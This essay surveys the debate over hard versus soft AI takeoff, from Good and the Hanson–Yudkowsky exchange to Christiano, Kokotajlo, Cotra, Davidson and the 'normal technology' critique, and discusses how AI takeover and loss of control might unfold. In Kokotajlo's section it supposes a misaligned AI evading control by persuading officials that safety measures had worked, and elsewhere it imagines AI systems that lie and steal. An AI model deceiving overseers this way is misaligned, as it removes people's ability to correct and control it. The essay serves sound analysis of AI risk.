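# Hard versus soft AI takeoff as the central question in AI risk

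## AI takeoff and the origin of the dispute

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long that period would last. A hard, or fast, takeoff would last months or less, too short a time for outsiders to respond while it happens. A soft, or slow, takeoff would last years or decades. Some researchers think that most disagreement about the dangers of AI comes down to which kind of takeoff people expect, and that public debate focuses on easier questions. Cotra argued in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that many people who are not very worried about an AI catastrophe now expect human-level AI quite soon, much as the worried do, but expect it to take a very long time after that to transform the real world.

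### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Both terms are imprecise (Cotra calls them "very slippery") because a system can be well ahead of people at one kind of task and behind them at another, so there may never be a particular day when AGI arrives.

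Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive, whereas takeoff speed is how quickly AI advances from AGI to superintelligence. Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2030, but one expects superintelligence in 2031 and the other in 2060. They have the same timeline to AGI but expect takeoffs of one year and thirty years.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It matters to the dispute because a faster takeoff leaves less time to find out whether alignment has worked.

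The usual reason for expecting AI to improve quickly after reaching human level is that AI research is itself intellectual work, so AI can do some of it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a small example from 2022, when researchers used an AI system to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers). Neural networks spend most of their computing time on such multiplications, so a better method can reduce the computing time needed to build the next network.

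The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how AI's share of the work of AI development might grow. Say a programming assistant does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. A better assistant does 5%, and a later one 50%. AGI, by definition, could do all of it, and a company could run millions of copies for much less than it costs to train millions of employees. Researchers call the general process recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. Ord uses the term even for cases in which people still do almost all the work, or in which the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which the loop is strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less.

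### Good's argument of 1965

The worry is about as old as computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, proposed the mechanism in 1959 and named it in 1965.

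Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He argued that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

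That proviso describes the alignment problem, but Good still favored building the machine. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. Most of the rest of the paper concerns a theory of how the brain works. It also includes a guess, which has held up well, that the first ultraintelligent machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

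Good's argument does not specify how long an intelligence explosion would take. As Ord points out, it relies on repetition, with one AI designing a second, the second designing a third, and so on. The speed of this process depends on how much better each machine is than the last and on how long each round takes. The word "explosion" fits reasonably well if a round takes a week and the gains do not shrink, but it is an odd description if a round takes ten years. Good's premises are compatible with both cases, and people have argued about the speed ever since.

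### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The argument became a dispute with two recognizable sides in 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), traded long posts there from June to December, and James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest pieces. MIRI later collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for the sudden rise in AI capability that Yudkowsky expected.

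Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be sudden and local. A single project would build an AI able to redesign itself, and past some threshold each improvement would make the next one easier, until that one system could outcompete the rest of the world. He thought nothing in history was a good guide to this, because earlier progress had not changed the human brain, which was doing the improving.

Hanson argued that growth would spread across an economy. He thought innovation comes mostly in small pieces from many places and leaks between competitors, so machines would improve together by sharing and trading improvements. This growth might change the world enormously without putting any one project in charge.

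Hanson made his case with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to take a set of tools useful for improving one another, improve them repeatedly in private, and then suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson asked why a small team with an AI should do so much better than Engelbart. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the ability to make tools.

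Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it. He described a small team that combines published research with a few deep insights of its own and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he admitted to having stolen. Hanson compared the scenario to a Bond villain whose island laboratory has out-invented everyone else, and thought that real technology does not come from such isolated groups.

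Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the debate format suggests. Both expected machines eventually to do most of the world's thinking. Hanson said there was a chance that Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on the problem. He also described a scenario close to Yudkowsky's, based on whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. An emulation is useless if it is only almost right, but once it works it is as capable as a person and easy to copy. If computing power were cheap when the last necessary technology was ready, the first lab to succeed could gain a very large lead. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely but did not rule it out.

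Before the debate, the audience split 45 to 40 in favor of the motion. Afterwards, it split 33 to 32 against. Hanson wrote that he had "won", keeping the word in quotation marks, and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates and that the result probably showed little about him. The larger change was that both sides lost support, with 20 fewer people taking a side after the debate.

The original dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky was at least as much about concentration as about speed, though later accounts often present it as a debate between fast and slow. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, for instance, has Hanson expecting something gradual, like the Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky expecting a process of hours to a few years. This is fair to Hanson's account of how inventions accumulate but less fair to his view of growth. The forecast that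 Yudkowsky was attacking in 2008 had the world economy doubling every month, and at Jane Street Hanson said that growth could happen very quickly on a world scale. "The issue is, how local will it be?" he said. Speed and concentration are easy to confuse because a project that improves much faster than everyone else soon leaves them behind, but an entire economy could also speed up at once, with no single winner.

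### Bostrom's three durations

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one, and sorted the possible answers into three categories. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* summarizes them as a fast takeoff, which takes minutes to days, a moderate takeoff, which takes months or years, and a slow takeoff, which takes decades or centuries. The speed matters because it affects how people can respond. A government has time to pass a law during a slow takeoff, but can do little during one that lasts only hours.

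Bostrom also gave the problem a simple form:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once machines reached human level, first because success would attract money and researchers, and then because the AI would do more and more of the work itself. The "crossover" is his term for the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Since he also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. The reading-group post set out his argument in ten steps and expressed doubts about it.

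Bostrom's labels differ from those used on the online forum LessWrong, which defines a hard takeoff as one lasting minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one lasting years or decades. Bostrom's moderate takeoff overlaps both categories, so two people who expect a rise lasting six months may still label it differently, as moderate on his scale or hard on LessWrong's.

### Christiano and the gradualist side

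Hanson had expected the first human-level machines to be emulated brains. During the 2010s, machine learning advanced much faster than brain scanning, and his version of the gradualist case began to look dated. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a new case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration and argued that the second was more likely.

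Christiano argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI before anybody builds the full version, and that the worse version will already transform the world. He concluded that the economy will be visibly in upheaval by the time superintelligence arrives, and he turned this prediction into a test based on how long world output takes to double. His argument draws partly on Hanson's work, but it does not require emulated brains, and it applies to the kind of AI that companies were building.

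Christiano was more of a gradualist than Yudkowsky, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Yudkowsky still expected that there would be little warning and that the decisive step would be a jump. In September 2021 the two met on Discord to work out where they disagreed. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano as defending soft takeoff there and Yudkowsky as defending hard takeoff, roughly the positions the two sides had held since 2018.

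### The revival in 2026

Until then, the dispute had been about machines that did not exist. In 2026 AI systems began to do a measurable share of AI research, and Ord notes that the leading companies talked increasingly about having an AI system do more of the work of designing its successor. People also expected AGI sooner. Cotra recalls that a decade earlier they had argued over whether it was more than a century away or might come within twenty years. With much of that disagreement gone, it had become harder to put off the question of what happens after AGI.

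By autumn the dispute had spread beyond specialist blogs. On September 27 the futurist Ramez Naam made the skeptic's case in Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, whose introduction reports that belief in a "fast takeoff" is widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. A day later the news site Axios reported a warning from AI pioneers that the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion, in Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced alongside his interview *Noam Brown* (2026) that Jane Street would return to its old question in October, with a new panel of four speakers in San Francisco.

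In November, Patel defended his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 against his readers' objections in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco or read on technology blogs centered on an intelligence explosion. He doubted that this was the right discussion to have in Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

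Christiano, meanwhile, had become one of the most alarmed people in the argument. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had come to predict very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and that he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. His 2018 claim that weaker systems would change the world before stronger ones arrived could still be true if the whole sequence took only a year or two, so he had not necessarily come to agree with Yudkowsky.

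## What hard and soft mean

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff in 2018 and was alarmed in 2026. These positions are compatible because "soft" can describe either the order of events or how long they take. In practice, "hard" and "soft" combine four questions: how long the rise takes, whether it includes a jump, whether one project or many are ahead, and whether outsiders can see it happening.

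### Four separate questions

Length is the simplest of these, and LessWrong defines hard and soft takeoff by length alone, with the boundary somewhere between months and years.

A jump, or discontinuity, is a sudden rise far above the earlier trend. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety center, treats continuity as a measure of surprise and notes that people often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably. A rise can be fast without a jump. If an AI system's score on some scale doubles every month, it will be 4,096 times as high after a year, but anyone who saw the first few months could have predicted the rest. Growth can even be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, as in a class of growth rates that Ord describes.

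A takeoff can also include a sudden jump and still take a long time. Suppose a new training method suddenly lets an AI that could handle only narrow tasks reason about almost anything. If the method needs far more chips than the world produces, the next big gains might take another twenty years, because more chip factories would have to be built first.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued most about who would be ahead during a takeoff. CeSIA expects a fast takeoff to favor a single leader, because the first system to improve quickly could leave the others behind. This is only a tendency. Five companies that hire from one another and buy the same chips could all go from AGI to superintelligence in the same six months. A government could take over its country's largest computing centers and remain the sole leader through a takeoff lasting fifteen years.

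Many definitions of takeoff assume that people will be able to see it happening, so visibility is easy to overlook. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ask both how quickly AI will improve after reaching human level and whether people will be able to observe this in time to respond. A takeoff's speed does not determine its visibility. If companies published test results every week, a six-month takeoff would be public throughout, though governments might still be too slow to act. Two rival powers could also keep their best systems secret throughout a decade-long takeoff.

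Outsiders currently see mostly what AI companies choose to show them. Sarma and colleagues point out that these companies own the most informative records of how much AI contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes.

Ordinary life is a poor guide too, because new technology takes time to spread. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a set of forecasts from June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander starts from an AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives even odds that AI will surpass the greatest human experts in most fields within four years of that point, and even odds that it will take less than ten years for AI to actually do half of those jobs. In most futures he considers likely, superhuman AI exists before AI of ordinary human ability has finished spreading through offices.

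### Clock time between levels of ability

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, with categories ranging from minutes to centuries. This is the most direct measure, but someone has to decide when AI has reached each level. The research group AI Impacts describes the criteria for takeoff having occurred as "generally ambiguous".

Alexander's forecasts show how much the length of a takeoff depends on the definition of superintelligence. If it means AI that is obviously better than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, his median takeoff from AGI is four years. He also considers a more demanding standard, closer to what Bostrom had in mind, in which an AI with its own laboratories and factories could produce a century of technological progress in one year. His median for that, from the same starting point, is ten years, with a 25% chance that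 it takes more than fifty.

Two people who agree about everything that will happen can still disagree about how long takeoff lasts, because they choose different start and end points. Stating both points solves this problem, but neither is easy to recognize, because an AI might surpass every physicist and still make mistakes that a child would avoid.

### Christiano's test of world output

Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth, which let him avoid defining superintelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without a complete four-year doubling before it. He expected a similar pattern at lower growth rates, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

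For output to double in *n* years, it must grow each year by

2^(1/n) − 1

A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. Recent world growth has been about 3% a year, which doubles output in roughly 23 years. "Slow" in Christiano's sense therefore means the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does now for four years, and then faster still. The idea behind the test is that, in a slow takeoff, people would live through several years of obvious upheaval before the most extreme period began.

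Suppose a company builds a superintelligence at the end of 2027 and world output doubles during 2028. For the takeoff to count as slow, output at the end of 2027 would have to be twice what it was at the start of 2024. If output grows 3% a year from 2024 through 2026, it rises by about 9%, so it would have to grow another 83% in 2027 alone. If it grew by less, the takeoff would count as fast, even if AI had improved smoothly for the previous ten years.

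The result changes if the economy responds more slowly. Suppose the same superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, but building factories and getting permits takes time. Output grows by 5% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 20% in 2030 and 45% in 2031, and then doubles in 2032. Because output had already doubled over the four years before 2032, the takeoff counts as slow, even though the superintelligence existed throughout. If output never doubles within a single year, the test gives no result.

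The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that if AI's part of the economy starts small and grows steadily but quickly, it has little effect on total output until it is nearly as large as everything else. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI and human workers are perfect substitutes, so total output is AI output plus human output.

If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1 and the total was 101. The total therefore almost doubled in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling, so the takeoff is barely slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when it goes from 50 to 200. Total output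 grew by only about half in the four years before that, and ordinary human growth does not make up the difference, so the takeoff is fast. In both cases, AI output grows at a constant rate, without a jump.

Christiano expected real takeoff to be slower than this model implies, partly because people and AI can produce more together than they would separately. Even so, he raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with almost all of that probability in cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. Meanwhile, his estimate of the chance of a sudden leap from ordinary life to superintelligence had fallen below 10%.

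Measures of output may also barely reflect very large differences in what AI can do. If AI makes half of the goods in a fixed shopping basket ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged, the whole basket costs 45% less. If it makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs 50% less. Christiano himself thought it fairly likely that takeoff would count as fast by some reasonable measures of output and slow by others, depending on the value placed on AI research.

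### Kokotajlo's objection

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks economic output is the wrong thing to measure, because it may not speed up until after people have lost control. He is mainly concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. More capable AI could cause both faster economic growth and a loss of control, but the two may require different abilities and come after different delays.

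Speeding up the whole economy means automating many jobs. For that, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design new products and build factories to make them. But gaining political power might take only one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run. An AI that wanted to avoid human control might have to do even less, perhaps only persuade officials that existing safety measures had worked and that people asking for more were paranoid.

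Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical comparison. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, since AI systems are not much like European empires, but the example shows that power can shift long before economic statistics reflect it.

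According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not convinced and answered that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions arrived. This is plausible if companies sell their best systems, but less so if they find it more profitable to keep those systems for their own research.

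Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions before the first potential point of no return:

- There are warning shots, meaning harmful but survivable AI incidents that could prompt people to act.
- The leading AI systems differ from one another.
- Many people are worried about the risk.
- Several projects are close to the front.
- The world has already become visibly strange.

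He admits that these conditions are hard to measure precisely, but he thinks it is more important for a definition to capture the right thing than to be exact.

Kokotajlo gives two examples in which the definitions lead to opposite results. In the first, weaker AI has been profitable and alarming for years, but the robots and other products it makes possible take so long to reach the market that growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. Kokotajlo considers this takeoff slow, but it is fast by Christiano's test. In the second, a government builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralizes its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, though Kokotajlo considers it fast.

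Yudkowsky's view is more extreme. He told Christiano that he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died, which means economic figures would show no sign of the danger beforehand.

### Cotra's years of progress per year

Cotra measures takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology. She defines one year of progress as the average annual improvement that scientists and engineers have made in technologies such as batteries, robots and spacecraft over the past twenty years. She then supposes that AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress each calendar year would bring after that.

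On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three views of AI takeoff. In the classic fast takeoff, AI systems improve their own software for months while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting superintelligence needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. In the slow version, AI still helps to improve AI, but the process does not speed up much until machines can also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. Outsiders would notice before AI had fully automated science, but the world would still become unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will make research modestly faster or only keep it from slowing down.

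This measure does not require deciding exactly when an AI becomes superintelligent. It also makes large differences easy to express, since Alexander's century of progress in one year is a score of 100. Its main weakness is that fields could have very different scores. If chip design advanced by thirty years and spacecraft by two, an average would describe neither well.

The score also stays low while AI is improving only its own software. Cotra notes that a graph of AI's intellectual abilities in her fast case would rise "rapidly but smoothly" from 2026 through 2029, while her graph of physical technology stays almost flat and then shoots up. She chose to show physical technology because it gives a better idea of how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. Her yardstick is therefore useful for judging when AI would affect them, but a regulator could not use it to judge how far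 the software had already advanced.

### Davidson's estimate and the trouble with "slow"

In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how long a takeoff without jumps would last. Astral Codex Ten summarizes his central forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

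The estimate depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI able to do 20% of jobs. He expected the effective compute of the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold each year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. The gap would take almost six years to close at fivefold growth, three at about 22-fold, and two at a hundredfold. Effective compute grows this fast because investment rises, chips and algorithms improve, and AI does more and more of the research.

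Davidson was very uncertain about these figures. He put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 25%, and of one longer than ten years at about 20%. When he instead counted from the time AI could do 20% of the work of AI research, the probability he gave to a takeoff shorter than three years fell from about 50% to 30%, because he expected AI research to be automated earlier than the economy as a whole.

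He was also estimating what AI could do, which may be well ahead of what people let it do. He expected aligned AI systems to take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because businesses are slow to adopt new technology, workers would resist it, and people would be cautious about handing over important decisions.

Davidson's three years mostly cover the approach to AGI. He thought the next stage, from AGI to superintelligence, would take between one and twelve months, which is a hard takeoff by LessWrong's definition. That estimate comes from a model built to represent the gradualist side. Astral Codex Ten compares the situation to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but far too steep.

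Davidson and many others consider "slow takeoff" a misnomer. The most obvious problem is that three years is not slow by ordinary standards. Most governments would struggle to write and enforce a major law in that time, let alone redesign their economies.

A gradual takeoff may reach superintelligence sooner than a sudden one. If AI helps with research from an early stage, each improvement speeds up the next. If progress depends on one late breakthrough, AI contributes little to its own development until then. Astral Codex Ten points out that when both takeoffs are plotted on the same graph, the "slow" curve is higher at every point.

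A writer known as Raemon complains about the resulting confusion in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. For years, Raemon thought a "slow takeoff" meant one that took more calendar time, while people on LessWrong were using the term to mean a smooth one. The two ideas were easy to mix up because Christiano, who helped popularize the term, happened to expect both smooth progress and a late AGI. Raemon worries that policymakers will make the same mistake and conclude that they have decades to prepare.

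Raemon suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". The first pair is clear about jumps but leaves out length, since progress can be smooth and still be over in six months. The second pair conveys length but not jumps, because LessWrong's own definition already uses those words for length. Some people avoid both pairs and give the unit of time, as in "a months-long takeoff", which is a little clumsy but hard to misunderstand.

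### Nine months inside a laboratory

Even with better names, some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a company's AI reaches human level in January. Over the next nine months, it helps build twenty new versions of itself, each 10% more capable than the last on the company's own tests. The company keeps them all private until October, when it releases the twentieth. Capability inside the laboratory never rose by more than 10% at a time, but the public goes straight from January's product to one almost seven times as capable.

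If October's version is a superintelligence, this is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's categories and a hard one by LessWrong's. Christiano's test can't be applied yet, because it depends on how world output changes after the release. Cotra's score stays near one year of progress per year until October, and starts to reflect the new system's abilities only then. Nobody outside the company knows how large its lead is. A rival might have been two weeks behind throughout, with its own unreleased versions, or it might still be working with something like January's AI.

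An engineer at the company would describe nine months of steady progress, while a government official would describe a sudden jump, and both would be right about what they saw. Their accounts differ because the company kept its progress secret, and governments can do something about secrecy. Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories share data on AI's role in their research with regulators or independent evaluators, possibly through a trusted consortium. With monthly reports, the official could have spotted the trend by early spring. The takeoff would still have lasted nine months, but the government would have had perhaps six months to act.

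## How the takeoff question differs from whether AI risk is real

Someone who says that AI risk is real, meaning that AI might take control away from people, is usually making several claims at once:

- AGI is possible.
- It will arrive soon.
- It will be hard to align.
- A misaligned AI could overpower people.
- AI will improve too quickly for people to correct their mistakes.

Only the last claim is about takeoff, and a person can accept the other four while rejecting it. Suppose a civil servant expects AGI in 2030, thinks nobody knows how to align it, and believes a misaligned superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity. She also expects progress from AGI to superintelligence to take thirty years. In her view, the AI systems of 2035 will sometimes lie and steal but will be too weak to get away with much. Researchers will learn from these failures, and governments will have time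 to ban the worst training methods before much stronger systems arrive. She can reasonably worry less than a colleague who agrees with her about everything else but expects superintelligence three months after AGI.

A person can believe in a hard takeoff without believing that AGI is near or that alignment is hard. They could expect AGI in 2090 and superintelligence a week later. Or they could expect both next year but think alignment will be easy, and so see the speed as good news.

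However, the claims affect one another. An AI that improves for months before anyone reacts will face weaker opposition, so it is more likely to overpower people. Whether a takeoff happens "too quickly" also depends on how fast human institutions can respond. A government that can halt a training run within a day might cope with a takeoff that would overwhelm a government that needs two years to pass a law.

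A case for AI risk can easily leave out takeoff speed. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (Shapira, 2026), a debate recorded in Berkeley in June, the podcaster Liron Shapira divides his case for likely extinction into three claims: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, people will fail to align the first ones, and the outcome would be deadly even if they succeeded. "Soon" refers to when superintelligence will arrive, and none of the three claims specifies how long the takeoff would last.

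### People who expect little or no takeoff

The takeoff question does not arise for people who think AGI is impossible. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this view to philosophers such as John Searle and Colin McGinn, who argued in the 1980s that machines could not have genuine intelligence. But the philosophers' argument is about whether a machine can really think, and a company that wants to speed up its research only needs a machine that can do the work. A program that understood nothing, in Searle's sense, might still find a better training method.

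Other skeptics accept that AGI may come soon but expect progress to continue at roughly its present pace. They usually point to bottlenecks. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that AI has to transform every essential step of innovation. If AI does half the work of a project instantly and the other half takes as long as before, the project finishes only twice as fast.

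In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) grants that superintelligence exists. Luuk lists six conditions for a sudden catastrophe, including that the AI has or quickly gains the knowledge it needs, turns that knowledge into control over the world, and then misuses it. Luuk mainly doubts that the AI could gain the knowledge quickly, because experiments take time.

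In Luuk's model, an AI looks for useful ideas by testing them one at a time. With probability *β*, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction *r* of the ideas are useful. Its chance of picking a useful idea is therefore

β + (1 − β)r

If one idea in ten is useful, an AI with a *β* of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with a *β* of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the smarter AI is about 4.8 times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare useful ideas become. It wastes fewer tests, but each test takes just as long. In Luuk's simulations, an AI that always chose the best idea still needed 902 units of time in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one where each test was a hundred times faster.

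The limit depends heavily on assuming that intelligence cannot shorten a test. A superintelligence might design quicker experiments or run thousands of them at once. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work could move much faster, and AI research is largely digital. Luuk counts anything from months to years as slow, so a four-month takeoff would be slow by Luuk's definition but hard by LessWrong's.

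### AI as Normal Technology

The best-known case against a fast takeoff is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades and that people can remain in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

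"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI affects society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider change in business practices, laws and habits that follows. AI can become more capable at the invention stage, but most of its benefits and harms come later, when people use it.

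The later stages also hold back the earlier ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades. Their developers needed data from real roads and could not safely collect it with thousands of cars that drove badly. On the view Steve Newman explains in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, each round of invention has to wait for people to use the results of the last one.

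This argument does not require AI to improve slowly. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complain about readers who came round to their view after a disappointing model release in 2025. They expect gradual effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so neither one bad model nor one breakthrough should change how convincing their thesis is. They reject fast takeoff, but their main claim is that society could not change suddenly, which depends less on how quickly the software improves.

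Their main opponents are the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving in 2027. They reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users of AI will set the pace, not the most cautious. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, but an AI company can use its latest model for its own research the day it is ready. They also doubt that learning from the real world must be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed decades only because current AI learns inefficiently.

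The diffusion argument has a serious problem, because slow adoption elsewhere does not slow down a company that can automate its research in private. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement alone would not produce superintelligence, because much of what limits powerful AI lies outside its technical design. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

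The two sides disagree even about how quickly AI has spread so far. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used AI for help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys probably measured different habits, but each side can cite a figure that supports what it already believed.

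The argument from slow diffusion also applies to only some of the risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow diffusion supports their forecast about jobs but not their view of misuse, since a criminal does not have to wait for a large organization to adopt AI. They rely on resilience to counter misuse, such as fixing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. For misaligned AI, they rely on monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what each system may do. Someone could therefore accept their economic forecast and still think they are too relaxed about safety.

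### People who expect a takeoff

Worried gradualists, most prominently Christiano, expect AI to transform the world gradually enough that people will see it happening and have time to correct mistakes, but they don't assume that people will use that time well. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier inventions.

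Those who expect a hard takeoff think there will be little chance to correct anything once it begins. In *AI 2027*, AI first automates programming. This speeds up research enough to produce an AI that can do all AI research, which leads to superintelligence before the year is over. The wider economy hardly changes until 2028.

Even the people behind this scenario are very uncertain about its speed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives a median of two years from an AI that can automate coding to superintelligence, but a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. He gives a median of about fifteen months for the first part, up to an AI better than top human experts at almost everything, which suggests the rest would take less than a year. He spends less time on slow takeoffs partly because "we can do stuff about them later."

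The same group wants to prevent the hard takeoff it forecasts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen want an international deal that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

### The debate between the two forecasts

On May 6, 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation held an online debate between Lifland and Kapoor. MacKenzie said in *Live Debate* that they would discuss whether "a major inflection in the development of superhuman systems is imminent" or whether treating AI as humanlike distorts policy. The first half is mostly about timelines.

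In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kalish describes a debate between Lifland and Kapoor, who agreed that AGI would not arrive overnight but gave very different dates for it. Kapoor stressed that AI is excellent at some work and poor at other work, and that industries would have to reorganize before they could benefit much. Lifland said this was plausible, but thought it more likely that recent progress would continue and soon produce an AI remote worker that is much faster than any person.

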